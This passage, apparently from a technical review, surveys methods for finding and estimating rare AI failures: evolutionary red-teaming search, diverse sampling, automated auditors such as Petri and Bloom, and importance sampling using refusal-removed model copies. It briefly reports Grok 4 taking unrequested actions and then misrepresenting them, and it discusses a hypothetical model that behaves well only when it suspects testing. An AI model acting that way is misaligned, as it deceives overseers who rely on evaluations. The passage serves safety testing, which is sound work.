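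A tester can avoid the grid by rewarding novelty directly. In this approach, the tester trains a model to write tests and gives each new test *x* a reward such as

$$\text{reward}(x)=\text{failure}(x)+\lambda\,\min_j d(x,x_j),$$

where the second term is the distance to the nearest earlier test. Without it, the model tends to repeat the first test that works, because the same success earns the same reward every time. With too large a λ, the model can earn high rewards for nonsense, which is unlike anything before it. Hajra and colleagues observed a similar limit when they selected responses for both quality and diversity. A greater weight on diversity exposed more failures up to a point, after which the responses became incoherent and the number of failures fell.

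### Breeding tests from near-failures

Evolutionary search creates new tests from the ones that came closest to causing a failure. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test applications based on language models. It starts with 20 random combinations of style, content and disturbance features, the same three groups used in the team's coverage experiments. A grader scores the system's answer to each resulting request from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The search then swaps features between the lowest-scoring requests, changes a few features at random and keeps the 20 lowest-scoring requests for the next round.

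The team compared *STELLAR* with random choice, combinations of four features at a time, and ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a table of feature combinations. On average, *STELLAR* found 2.5 times as many failures as the alternatives, and up to 4.3 times as many. In the safety study of six models, the share of *STELLAR*'s requests that led to failures ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B.

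The failures were not more varied, however. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all the methods by similarity and calculated the share of groups that each method reached:

| Model | *STELLAR* | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen (small model) | 86% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% |

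Random choice reached more groups on four of the six models, although it found fewer failures and so had fewer chances to reach each group. The paper attributes this to weak models, on which failures are easy to find. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3 well, since it is one of the large models in the study. A simpler explanation is that the search is designed to return to whatever has worked.

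A second study tested an industrial navigation assistant from BMW that recommends restaurants and other destinations to drivers. The team sorted the failures they found into nine types and showed them to an expert with seven years of experience testing such systems. Two types were new to him. In one, a slightly garbled request made the system misunderstand the name of a place, and in the other, the system gave the driver technical text meant for its own software. He recognised a third type, in which the system wrongly switched language, but had never seen it in this form.

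These two discoveries are the best evidence that automated generation can find failures that differ in kind from those already known. They are weaker evidence for evolutionary search in particular, because the simpler methods also found both types, along with the other seven. *STELLAR* accounted for 83% of the failures involving misunderstood names and 60% of those with technical text. The 60% is lower than its share of six other types, so there is little reason to think *STELLAR* is especially good at finding failures with technical text.

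Evolutionary search depends on near-failures to guide it. The refund agent behaves perfectly until all three conditions are present, so a scenario with two of them scores the same as a scenario with none, and the search would have to find the first failure by luck. If stale data alone made the agent's answers slightly worse, and a closed account made them worse still, the search could approach the forbidden refund step by step.

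### Sampling different responses to the same request

A model may also fail in only a few of its possible responses to an ordinary request. Testers can find these failures by sampling many responses, as Angell and colleagues did with 10,000 per request, but most of the responses will be near-identical refusals. Hajra and colleagues developed a method called PDPS, which abandons repetitive responses before the model finishes writing them.

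In the version that returns 16 responses, the model first writes 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). PDPS keeps 256 of these, extends them by 64 tokens, keeps 64, extends them by 128, and finally keeps 16 and completes them. At each stage it looks for the subset *A* with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}q(s)+\lambda\,h(A),$$

where *q*(*s*) measures how probable the model finds its own text and *h*(*A*) is the average embedding distance within the subset. Finding the best subset exactly would take too long, so PDPS adds one response at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible value.

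The team tested four open models on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks and counted a success if at least one response to a request was harmful:

| Responses returned | PDPS | Ordinary sampling | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 45% | 43% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% | 61% |

The comparison favors PDPS because it leaves out the openings that the method discards. At full length, the 16-response version generates about 94,000 tokens, as many as 184 ordinary responses. Ordinary sampling succeeded on 70% of requests with 64 responses and about 96% with 1,024, so with 184 it might reach roughly 80%. The main advantage of the 16-response version is therefore having only 16 responses to grade instead of 184. The 64-response version has a clearer advantage, because it uses as many tokens as 208 ordinary responses but matches the success rate of 1,024.

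The harmful responses also seem more varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, PDPS did better than both alternatives on all nine diversity measures. Its embedding distance is higher partly because it selects for distance, but distinct-2 also rose, to between 0.71 and 0.77.

In a more practical test of this variety, Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid the harmful responses each method had found, then sampled 64 new responses per request. Before training, 75% of requests produced at least one harmful response. This fell to 41% after training on the results of diverse beam search, 36% with ordinary sampling and 24% with PDPS. More varied examples probably helped, but PDPS also finds harmful responses to more requests, so it may have helped by supplying more examples.

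### Small changes to one scenario

Generators often produce close variants of a scenario, and it isn't obvious how much these add. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a different kind of test, a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

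The team ran 18 models six times on every question. If a model answers question *j* correctly *c*ⱼ times, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

which is the chance that four runs picked at random from each question's six are all correct. This makes the score very sensitive to failures. A single wrong answer in six reduces that question's factor to one third.

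The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. Three models show where the losses occur:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question lowers Astra's score by 0.3 points, and adding the variants lowers it by another 5.1. Astra fails certain questions almost every time, so a tester learns much more by changing them slightly than by asking them again. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the drop in score came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

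A model that failed one variant in a family usually passed the others, so a family is more than a single scenario. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5% is close to the 77.4% it would have if its failures on the four variants were independent. Kelly and colleagues put the correlation within families (ρ) at 0.09 to 0.20 for these twelve models. Four variants therefore provide as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent questions, by the usual formula for clustered samples, 4/(1 + 3ρ).

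This suggests that passing one version of a safety scenario is fairly weak evidence that a model would pass similar versions. The effect may differ in size for safety scenarios, since these tests measure accuracy and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual mistakes. The team also kept a variant only if it made at least one of seven earlier models fail, so ordinary rewordings could well cause fewer failures, or failures that occur together more often.

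### Automated scenario builders and auditors

Anthropic's Bloom and Petri generate whole conversations. Bloom measures one behaviour in depth, while Petri explores many. Both use one language model to play the user and invent the results of any tool calls, and another to grade the conversation.

Bloom starts from a written description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model works out how the behaviour might appear and writes scenarios. The same model or another one then acts out each scenario with the model under test. A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

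A diversity setting controls what share of the tests are new scenarios rather than variations. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten separate scenarios and four variations of each. According to *Petri Bloom*, by the nonprofit Meridian Labs, the version that the lab now maintains lets a tester name the variations, such as adding emotional pressure, so five scenarios and two variations of each make 15 tests.

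Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours. To check that Bloom measures something real, they also compared models instructed to show ten unusual behaviours with the same models without those instructions. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about as often as the instructed one.

Bloom's developers didn't compare the variety of its scenarios with that of other methods, but one experiment suggests that it can produce a different kind of test. When prompted, without examples, to test whether a model favours itself as a judge, Bloom used a valid format that differed from the one Anthropic had used before. However, the older format provoked the behaviour more reliably.

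Petri begins with a short instruction called a seed, which describes a situation to explore. The auditor model invents the details, talks to the model under test and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. The current version of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. Much of the variety comes from people. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how researchers brainstorm situations, draw on real incidents and discard ideas that seem redundant. That release added 70 seeds, including some about collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics, for a total of 181.

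Anthropic used Petri to compare models but did not compare Petri with other ways of finding failures, and it reported average scores instead of a count of distinct failures. Some findings were still quite specific. For example, Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. Tests based on a list of separate harms might cover both behaviours but not in sequence.

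### A search's success rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the shop runs an evolutionary search against its refund agent. Since 60 of the 1,080 combinations trigger the fault, random choice would find one after about 18 conversations. The search might then mostly test variations of that combination, and 800 of its 1,000 conversations might end in a forbidden refund. The shop would learn that the fault exists and which conditions cause it, but all 800 failures would come from the same fault. The 80% failure rate also wouldn't measure how often customers would encounter the fault, which is once in 100 million conversations.

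The rule of three also wouldn't apply to a search that found no failures, because the search's conversations aren't random draws from deployment. Estimating a failure rate from the results requires knowing how likely each test is in real use. Methods based on importance sampling track that likelihood, but these searches don't.

The same problem affects the auditors. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could provoke each behaviour. Even these comparisons can mislead when the search adapts to each model. In a later study of individual failures, Anthropic notes that a low failure rate for one model may only mean that nobody found the version of the situation most likely to make it fail.

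A discovered failure also matters more if something similar could happen in deployment. Generated scenarios are often implausible, so models may recognise them as tests. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor revise unlikely messages. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But greater realism can also hide failures. The changes made several models less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative, probably because opportunities to misbehave had become harder to notice.

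*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more realistic user messages didn't make whole conversations harder to distinguish from real use, because the harmful situations and the unnatural course of the conversations still showed that they were tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had more success by giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployment. In tests of whether models cheat on tasks, this raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. Realism may matter little for this behaviour, or the tests may still have been too easy to recognise. Anthropic has since released an add-on for Petri that runs the model inside the software used in deployment.

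### Blind spots shared by generator, grader and tested model

An automated test reveals a failure only if the generator creates the right situation, the tested model fails and the grader detects the failure. When the same model or similar ones fill these roles, one gap in knowledge can hide the failure. For example, if an auditor invents the refund agent's tool results and never makes the data stale, no number of conversations would reveal that the agent mishandles stale data.

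This overlap is common. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to write, run and grade the tests in their comparison, which included other Claude models. In the navigation studies by Sorokin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the requests and graded the answers. Its grading scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no missed failures. A search guided by such a grader will also drift towards requests that the grader misjudges, so some of the failures it finds may be grading errors.

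Changing the model that acts out a scenario can make a large difference to the results. When Gupta and colleagues had different models act out the same scenarios, most produced a clear gap, about six points out of ten, between an ordinary model and one instructed to become ever more cheerful. With GPT-5 as the actor, the gap was only one point. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instruction had little effect.

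Petri 2.0 reduces this dependence by using auditors from two companies and graders from three. That helps when the companies' models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In one family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although reviewers had confirmed that the question had a clear answer. A grader from a second company would probably not have caught that mistake. For the refund agent, the shop's payment records would be a better check, because they show a forbidden refund whether or not any model recognises it as one.

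## Estimating the probability of a rare failure by targeted sampling

Unlike an evolutionary search, importance sampling can favour failures and still estimate their true rate. The tester samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then divides the weight of each failure by how many times more likely the alteration made it.

### Weighting each failure

Let *s* be whatever the tester samples, which may be a scenario, a response or both. Write *P*(*s*) for its probability in ordinary use, *Q*(*s*) for its probability under the altered distribution, and *f*(*s*) for the grader's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*s*) gives

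$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_s P(s)\,f(s)=\sum_s Q(s)\,\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,f(s).$$

The right-hand side is an average over samples from *Q*. The tester can therefore draw *n* samples from *Q* and compute

$$\text{estimate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(s_i)\,f(s_i),\qquad w(s)=\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

The ratio *w*(*s*) is the sample's weight. The estimate is correct on average for any *Q* that gives some probability to every failure that can occur under *P*.

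Suppose a tester draws 500 samples from the altered distribution, 20% of them are failures, and those failures have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 ordinary samples, the tester would expect 0.05 failures and would most likely see none. If all 100 failures have the same weight, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million samples for the same precision.

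The shop could reweight its scripted suite in the same way. The suite runs each of the 1,080 combinations once, and 60 of them (5.6%) end in a forbidden refund. If the three conditions are independent, those 60 have an average weight of 1.8 in 10 million, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100 million. But the shop has to know *P*(*s*) to calculate the weights. If stale data and conflicting instructions share a cause, but the shop multiplies the three frequencies as if they were independent, the weights and the estimate will be fifty times too small, and running more conversations would not reveal the mistake.

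This problem does not arise when the tester samples only a language model's responses to one fixed request. The model computes a probability for every token it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives *P*(*s*) exactly.

### Uneven weights and missing failures

The worked example assumed equal weights. Suppose instead that 99 of the 100 failures have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.04. The estimate is still about 1 in 10,000, but four fifths of it comes from a single sample. If a failure with such a large weight turns up once in 500 samples on average, 37% of tests will contain none, and their estimates will be about five times too low. Those tests will also look the most precise, because all their weights are similar.

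Weights become very uneven for long responses because each weight is a product of per-token ratios. If two 200-token responses differ by 5% per token in the ratio between the two distributions, their weights differ by a factor of about 17,000.

An altered distribution can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the shop tests only conversations that combine stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions. All of them end in a forbidden refund, and the weighted estimate is 1 in 100 million, which is correct for this kind of failure. If a fifth of customers ask about late parcels, the late-parcel fault occurs in 1 in 250,000 conversations, 400 times as often, but the estimate omits it. Repeating the test would give the same estimate each time.

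A standard precaution is to draw a share α of the samples from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the shop could find the late-parcel fault, but it would need about 2.5 million conversations to see it once. The precaution therefore makes the method valid but still inefficient for failures the tester didn't expect.

Grading mistakes can distort the estimate even more than they do in ordinary sampling. In the worked example, the 400 samples that aren't failures represent nearly all of the ordinary distribution, so their average weight is about 1.25. If the grader wrongly marks one of them as a failure, it adds about 1.25/500 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure rate.

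### Unsafe versions of a language model

To use importance sampling on a language model, a tester needs a second model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise writes much like the first. Angell and colleagues make one by activation steering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it runs. The difference between the model's average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the model further from the original and makes the importance weights more uneven.

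Two adjustments reduce this problem. One blends the steered model's probabilities with the original model's at every token. The other uses the steered model to generate only the opening of a response and the original model to generate the rest. Since the original model generates the later tokens, their probability ratios are all 1, and the weight depends only on the opening. This makes sense for refusals, because a model that has begun to comply will often continue.

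The best possible altered distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one sample would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate, but Angell and colleagues use a tenth of their requests to find the settings that come closest to it. They then use the same settings for every request.

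They tested this on the 313 harmful requests and five open models from their repeated-sampling experiment. In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equal with one answer per request, as both failed on 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 samples, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was 74% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. With importance sampling, they obtained similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

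The gain is much smaller than the 2,500-fold saving in the worked example, partly because real weights are uneven. The test of accuracy was also limited, because Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain only about one failure when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. They left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, this excluded 82% of the requests, including all the rarest failures, so the method's accuracy there is mostly untested.

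The same approach worked for behaviours that the prompts did not request. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading but harmless questions to test for sycophancy and another 20 to test for invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure the effect of their 25 rewordings of each request. (Grok-3 wrote the rewordings but refused to for four requests about biosecurity.) Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion when it was asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 in 1,000 when the request was reworded as "What are ways to belittle someone based on their gender?"

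The high estimates are more trustworthy than the low ones. Angell and colleagues sampled the original model directly on the most dangerous rewordings, and harmful answers appeared after about as many samples as predicted. An estimate of 5 in a trillion is too small to check that way, and it would be too low if the steered model rarely produced some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. For Qwen2.5-7B, one rewording of this question had an estimate of 14%, while the original wording had an estimate of exactly zero, which means only that the steered model produced no harmful answer to it in the test.

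### Extrapolating from the unsafe version

A tester can also avoid weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself and measure how the failure rate changes with the proportions of the blend. They use Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed. The blend averages the two models' scores for each possible next token, with the proportions set by α, which runs from 0 (the unsafe copy) to 1 (the original).

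When the failure rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. If a blend complies with a harmful request 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, extending the line gives 0.1% at α = 0.8 and 0.01% at α = 1, which is the original model. The tester can thus estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 without seeing the original model fail.

However, extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the tester had measured 0.8% instead of 1% at α = 0.6, the final estimate would have been about half as large. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by fitting the line to many blends, but they acknowledge that they have only observed the line to be straight and that this might not hold elsewhere.

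The "30×" in the title also measures only how efficiently the method sorts requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts, and tried to identify which would succeed at least once in 100,000. Their method separated those requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. This helps in choosing which requests to investigate, but the estimated rates could still all be wrong by the same factor, since that would not change the ranking.

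Their method also beat a simple version of importance sampling. That version sampled whole responses from the unsafe copy, without the blending or switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

### Making traffic more dangerous

Driving researchers use importance sampling to vary the situation instead of the system's response. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tests a car on two kilometres of simulated Californian motorway that it shares with five others. The ordinary distribution *P* covers the starting positions and speeds of those cars and the behaviour of their drivers, which the team modelled on recordings of real traffic.

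The team found a suitable *Q* with the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

1. Run a batch of simulations and record how close each came to a collision.
2. Select the most dangerous few per cent.
3. Shift the distribution towards the conditions in those runs, taking account of their weights.
4. Repeat with the new distribution.

In the resulting traffic, other cars boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as frequent. For one of the rarest, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, 100,000 ordinary simulations gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of targeted simulations gave about the same estimate with a standard error of 9. O'Kelly and colleagues also report that testing was 10P to 300P times faster than real driving, where P is the number of processors, but much of that speed-up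 comes from running simulations in parallel and faster than real time.

The gain is modest because the method changes hundreds of variables at once, and each change makes the weights more uneven. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that testers could avoid this by having the surrounding cars drive normally except at a few selected moments, when one makes a hostile move. The ratio of probabilities is 1 at every other moment, so the weight is the product of only a few ratios.

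Learning when to be hostile is the hard part. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this by trial and error. They dealt with the rarity of dangerous moments as Liu and Feng describe, by discarding the moments that contain no danger and training only on the rest. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps from training.

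Cars crashed in 1.58 out of 10 million ordinary 400-metre tests, but in 3.21 out of 1,000 tests with the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, mix of crash types and impact speeds matched. To measure the crash rate to within 30%, the team needed 190 million ordinary tests but 91,000 with the trained traffic, a 2,100-fold reduction. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the trained traffic, but uneven weights removed roughly nine tenths of that potential gain.

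The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. To reach the same precision, they needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. These results account for the upper end of the reported speedup, which ranges from 1,000 to 100,000 times. They are harder to verify than the simulations because nobody can drive a real car through 20 million tests to check the estimate. The margin of error is also calculated from the same small set of tests, so it can't reflect a kind of crash that none of them contained.

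In one experiment, Feng and colleagues let the network learn from crashes in the traffic it was itself controlling. The crash rate in that traffic rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate of the ordinary crash rate came out too low. A tester who chose between altered distributions by how many failures each produced would have chosen the worse one.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

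Sometimes a tester has no good altered distribution to start from. Nested-event sampling builds one gradually by treating a rare event as the last in a series of less rare ones. If every event *F*₂ is also an *F*₁, every *F*₃ is also an *F*₂, and so on, then

$$P(F_4)=P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times P(F_3\mid F_2)\times P(F_4\mid F_3).$$

If four successive steps each have a conditional probability of 1 in 10, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below 10%.

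The tester needs a score that measures how close each sample came to failure. After drawing 1,000 ordinary samples, the tester keeps the 100 with the highest scores and uses the lowest of those scores as a cutoff. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 samples, keeping the earlier version whenever a change drops the score below the cutoff. This continues until there are again 1,000 samples, all scoring at or above the cutoff. The tester then keeps the 100 highest-scoring of these and repeats the process with a new cutoff.

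Four steps take 3,700 tests, because each step after the first reuses 100 samples. If the samples were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 tests to match that. The real error is larger because altered copies resemble one another.

Nested sampling, like evolutionary search, would not help with the shop's forbidden refund if the score came from the agent's behaviour, because there are no near-failures to build on. The shop could instead use the conditions as steps, starting with stale data, then adding a closed account, then adding conflicting instructions. That would measure how often the conditions occur together instead of assuming that they are independent, but the shop would have to know which three conditions to look for.

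### Overlong and repetitive answers

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply nested sampling to language models with a method called RareTrap. They study two behaviours that waste computing power and have a natural score: writing at least 20,000 tokens, and repetition. Repetition is scored as 1 minus the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, so text that repeats itself endlessly scores close to 1.

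Nested sampling needs prompts that can change in small steps, so RareTrap represents each prompt as a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model (the surrogate), and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change in the numbers usually changes only some of the tokens. The process does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence. The method only needs to send text to the model under test and read its reply, so it works through an ordinary paid interface.

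For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the steps were:

| Length of response | Share of the previous step | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least 878 tokens | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| at least 1,719 tokens | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| at least 8,118 tokens | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| at least 20,000 tokens | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 3,000 |

This took 3,700 evaluations. With the same number, ordinary sampling would have produced about one response of that length. The figure given for RareTrap in the paper's abstract, "as few as 200 evaluations", applies only to common behaviours. The team first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 trigger the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 experiments on open models. Those 16 estimates came from ordinary sampling and were for probabilities above 10%. All the rarer cases took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

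Across ten open models given the same distribution of prompts, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the probability was 1.3%. In nearly all of its overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, and the user would have received no text.

These numbers depend heavily on the surrogate. When Nemotron-Nano-9B supplied the embedding space, 54.5% of its responses were overlong, compared with 0.9% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The warning matters because real prompts are hardly ever 40 tokens chosen by a random formula. A developer could still use the numbers to compare two versions of a model, as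 long as the surrogate stays the same.

Eshra and colleagues also checked four of their estimates by running RareTrap five times on each and comparing the averages with estimates from ordinary sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

### Very rare text from a very small model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studied much rarer outputs by working with a tiny model. TinyStories-8M writes simple children's stories, and the team estimated how often it would write something very hard to read. Every story began with the same words about a rhinoceros in a big forest. The score φ was a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length.

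Their altered distribution favours high or low scores by an adjustable amount:

$$P_\lambda(s)\propto e^{-\lambda\varphi(s)}\,P(s).$$

To sample from it, they cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the ending, and accept or reject the new version based on how the score changed. They repeat this with ten increasingly strong settings of λ in each direction. They then combine all the samples with some ordinary ones, weighting each to recover the original distribution. Because the model writes every new ending, its probabilities cancel out, so the method needs only the model's text.

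Ordinary sampling produced few or no stories at the extremes, while the targeted method produced stories across the whole range with about the same number of generated tokens. According to a summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion.

That figure is rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some tail estimates changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which may be enough for a developer to judge whether a failure will occur daily or never.

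The least readable stories were unsophisticated. Many repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character called "Trurururu", and the model assigned them surprisingly high probabilities. A developer who knew this could stop such a story early by counting repeated tokens, without waiting to score the finished text for readability. To apply the method to safety failures, developers would first need to find a score that rises smoothly as a response becomes more dangerous.

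### Estimating without a failing example

Importance sampling and nested sampling both work only if some of the sampled inputs cause failures. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, want to estimate a failure's probability even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

They illustrate the idea with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular code is computationally infeasible, so no sampling method would succeed. Yet anyone who understands the model can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that code as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

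ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why this might matter for safety. A model that intends to cause harm could behave well whenever it suspects a test. It would occasionally mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for testers to catch it. An estimate based on the model's internal workings might still distinguish it from a well-meaning model. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because the probability of a deliberate catastrophe should be vastly higher than that of an accidental one.

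In ARC's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, multiplying their probabilities gives 1 in 10⁴⁰. Like the shop's calculation, this assumes the features are independent. If one cause activates all 20 together, the true probability is 1 in 100. The example is only an illustration, and a practical method would have to discover such dependence inside the network. ARC also assumes a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and says nobody yet knows how to build a good one.

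In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often small models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token when given random text. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method could use the equivalent of about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

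Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated which changes to the input would make the target token more likely, then sampled inputs with those changes more often. The other two estimated the probability without searching for inputs that produce the token. The better of these split the model's internal activity into two parts and combined every observed first part with every observed second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 10,000 real samples into 100 million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token.

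The two importance-sampling methods performed best. The recombination method came third, and the simplest method barely beat a constant guess. The failures in this experiment were possible to find, so it didn't test the kind of problem where ARC's approach has an advantage. It does show, as ARC acknowledges, that the approach was still weaker wherever the alternatives work.

### Which distribution each estimate describes

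All of these methods produce something called the probability of a failure, but they describe different populations:

| Method | What varies | Access needed | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | the response | the model's internal parameters | one exact request |
| Pernice and Aranguri | the response | next-token scores from the model and a less safe version | one exact request |
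| Dorman and colleagues | the response | the model's text | one exact prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | the prompt | the model's text | artificial prompts based on a surrogate |
| ARC's 2024 comparison | the prompt | the model's internal activity | random text with independent tokens |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | other cars' positions, speeds and drivers | a simulator connected to the driving software | simulated traffic on one stretch of motorway |
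| Feng and colleagues | other cars' manoeuvres | a simulator or a car on a test track | a model of ordinary traffic |

The driving estimates come closest to a deployment rate, because they use a distribution of ordinary traffic based on recordings of real drivers. They are only as accurate as that traffic model, as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, and the model omits a lot. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather or roadworks, so we can infer little about driving in fog from their crash rate.

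The speed-ups can't be ranked either, because a large one may be due more to the rarity of the failure than to the method. Ordinary sampling takes longer when failures are rarer, so a method tested on crashes that happen once in 6 million runs can show a much larger gain than one tested on answers that occur once in 10,000.

A developer with its own logs could combine the two kinds of estimate by drawing real requests at random, using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability *p*(*x*) for each, and averaging the results. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, with a model of ordinary users in place of the logs. They also describe how to extend the method to whole conversations, although this requires a simulated user and the weights would multiply across turns.

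With this method, the shop could need fewer than the 50,000 or so responses it now takes to see the late-parcel fault once. But it would need a version of its agent that makes this mistake more often. Removing the refusal direction wouldn't help, because refunding ten times the price is unrelated to refusing. The shop would have to steer the agent towards wrong amounts, and it would think of that only if it already suspected that the agent gets amounts wrong.

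## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Importance sampling and nested sampling both steer testing towards failures. A tester can instead run a small test without changing the distribution, measure how close each query came to failing, and extrapolate to the much larger number of queries in deployment. This relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the most extreme result in the test, where there is no data.

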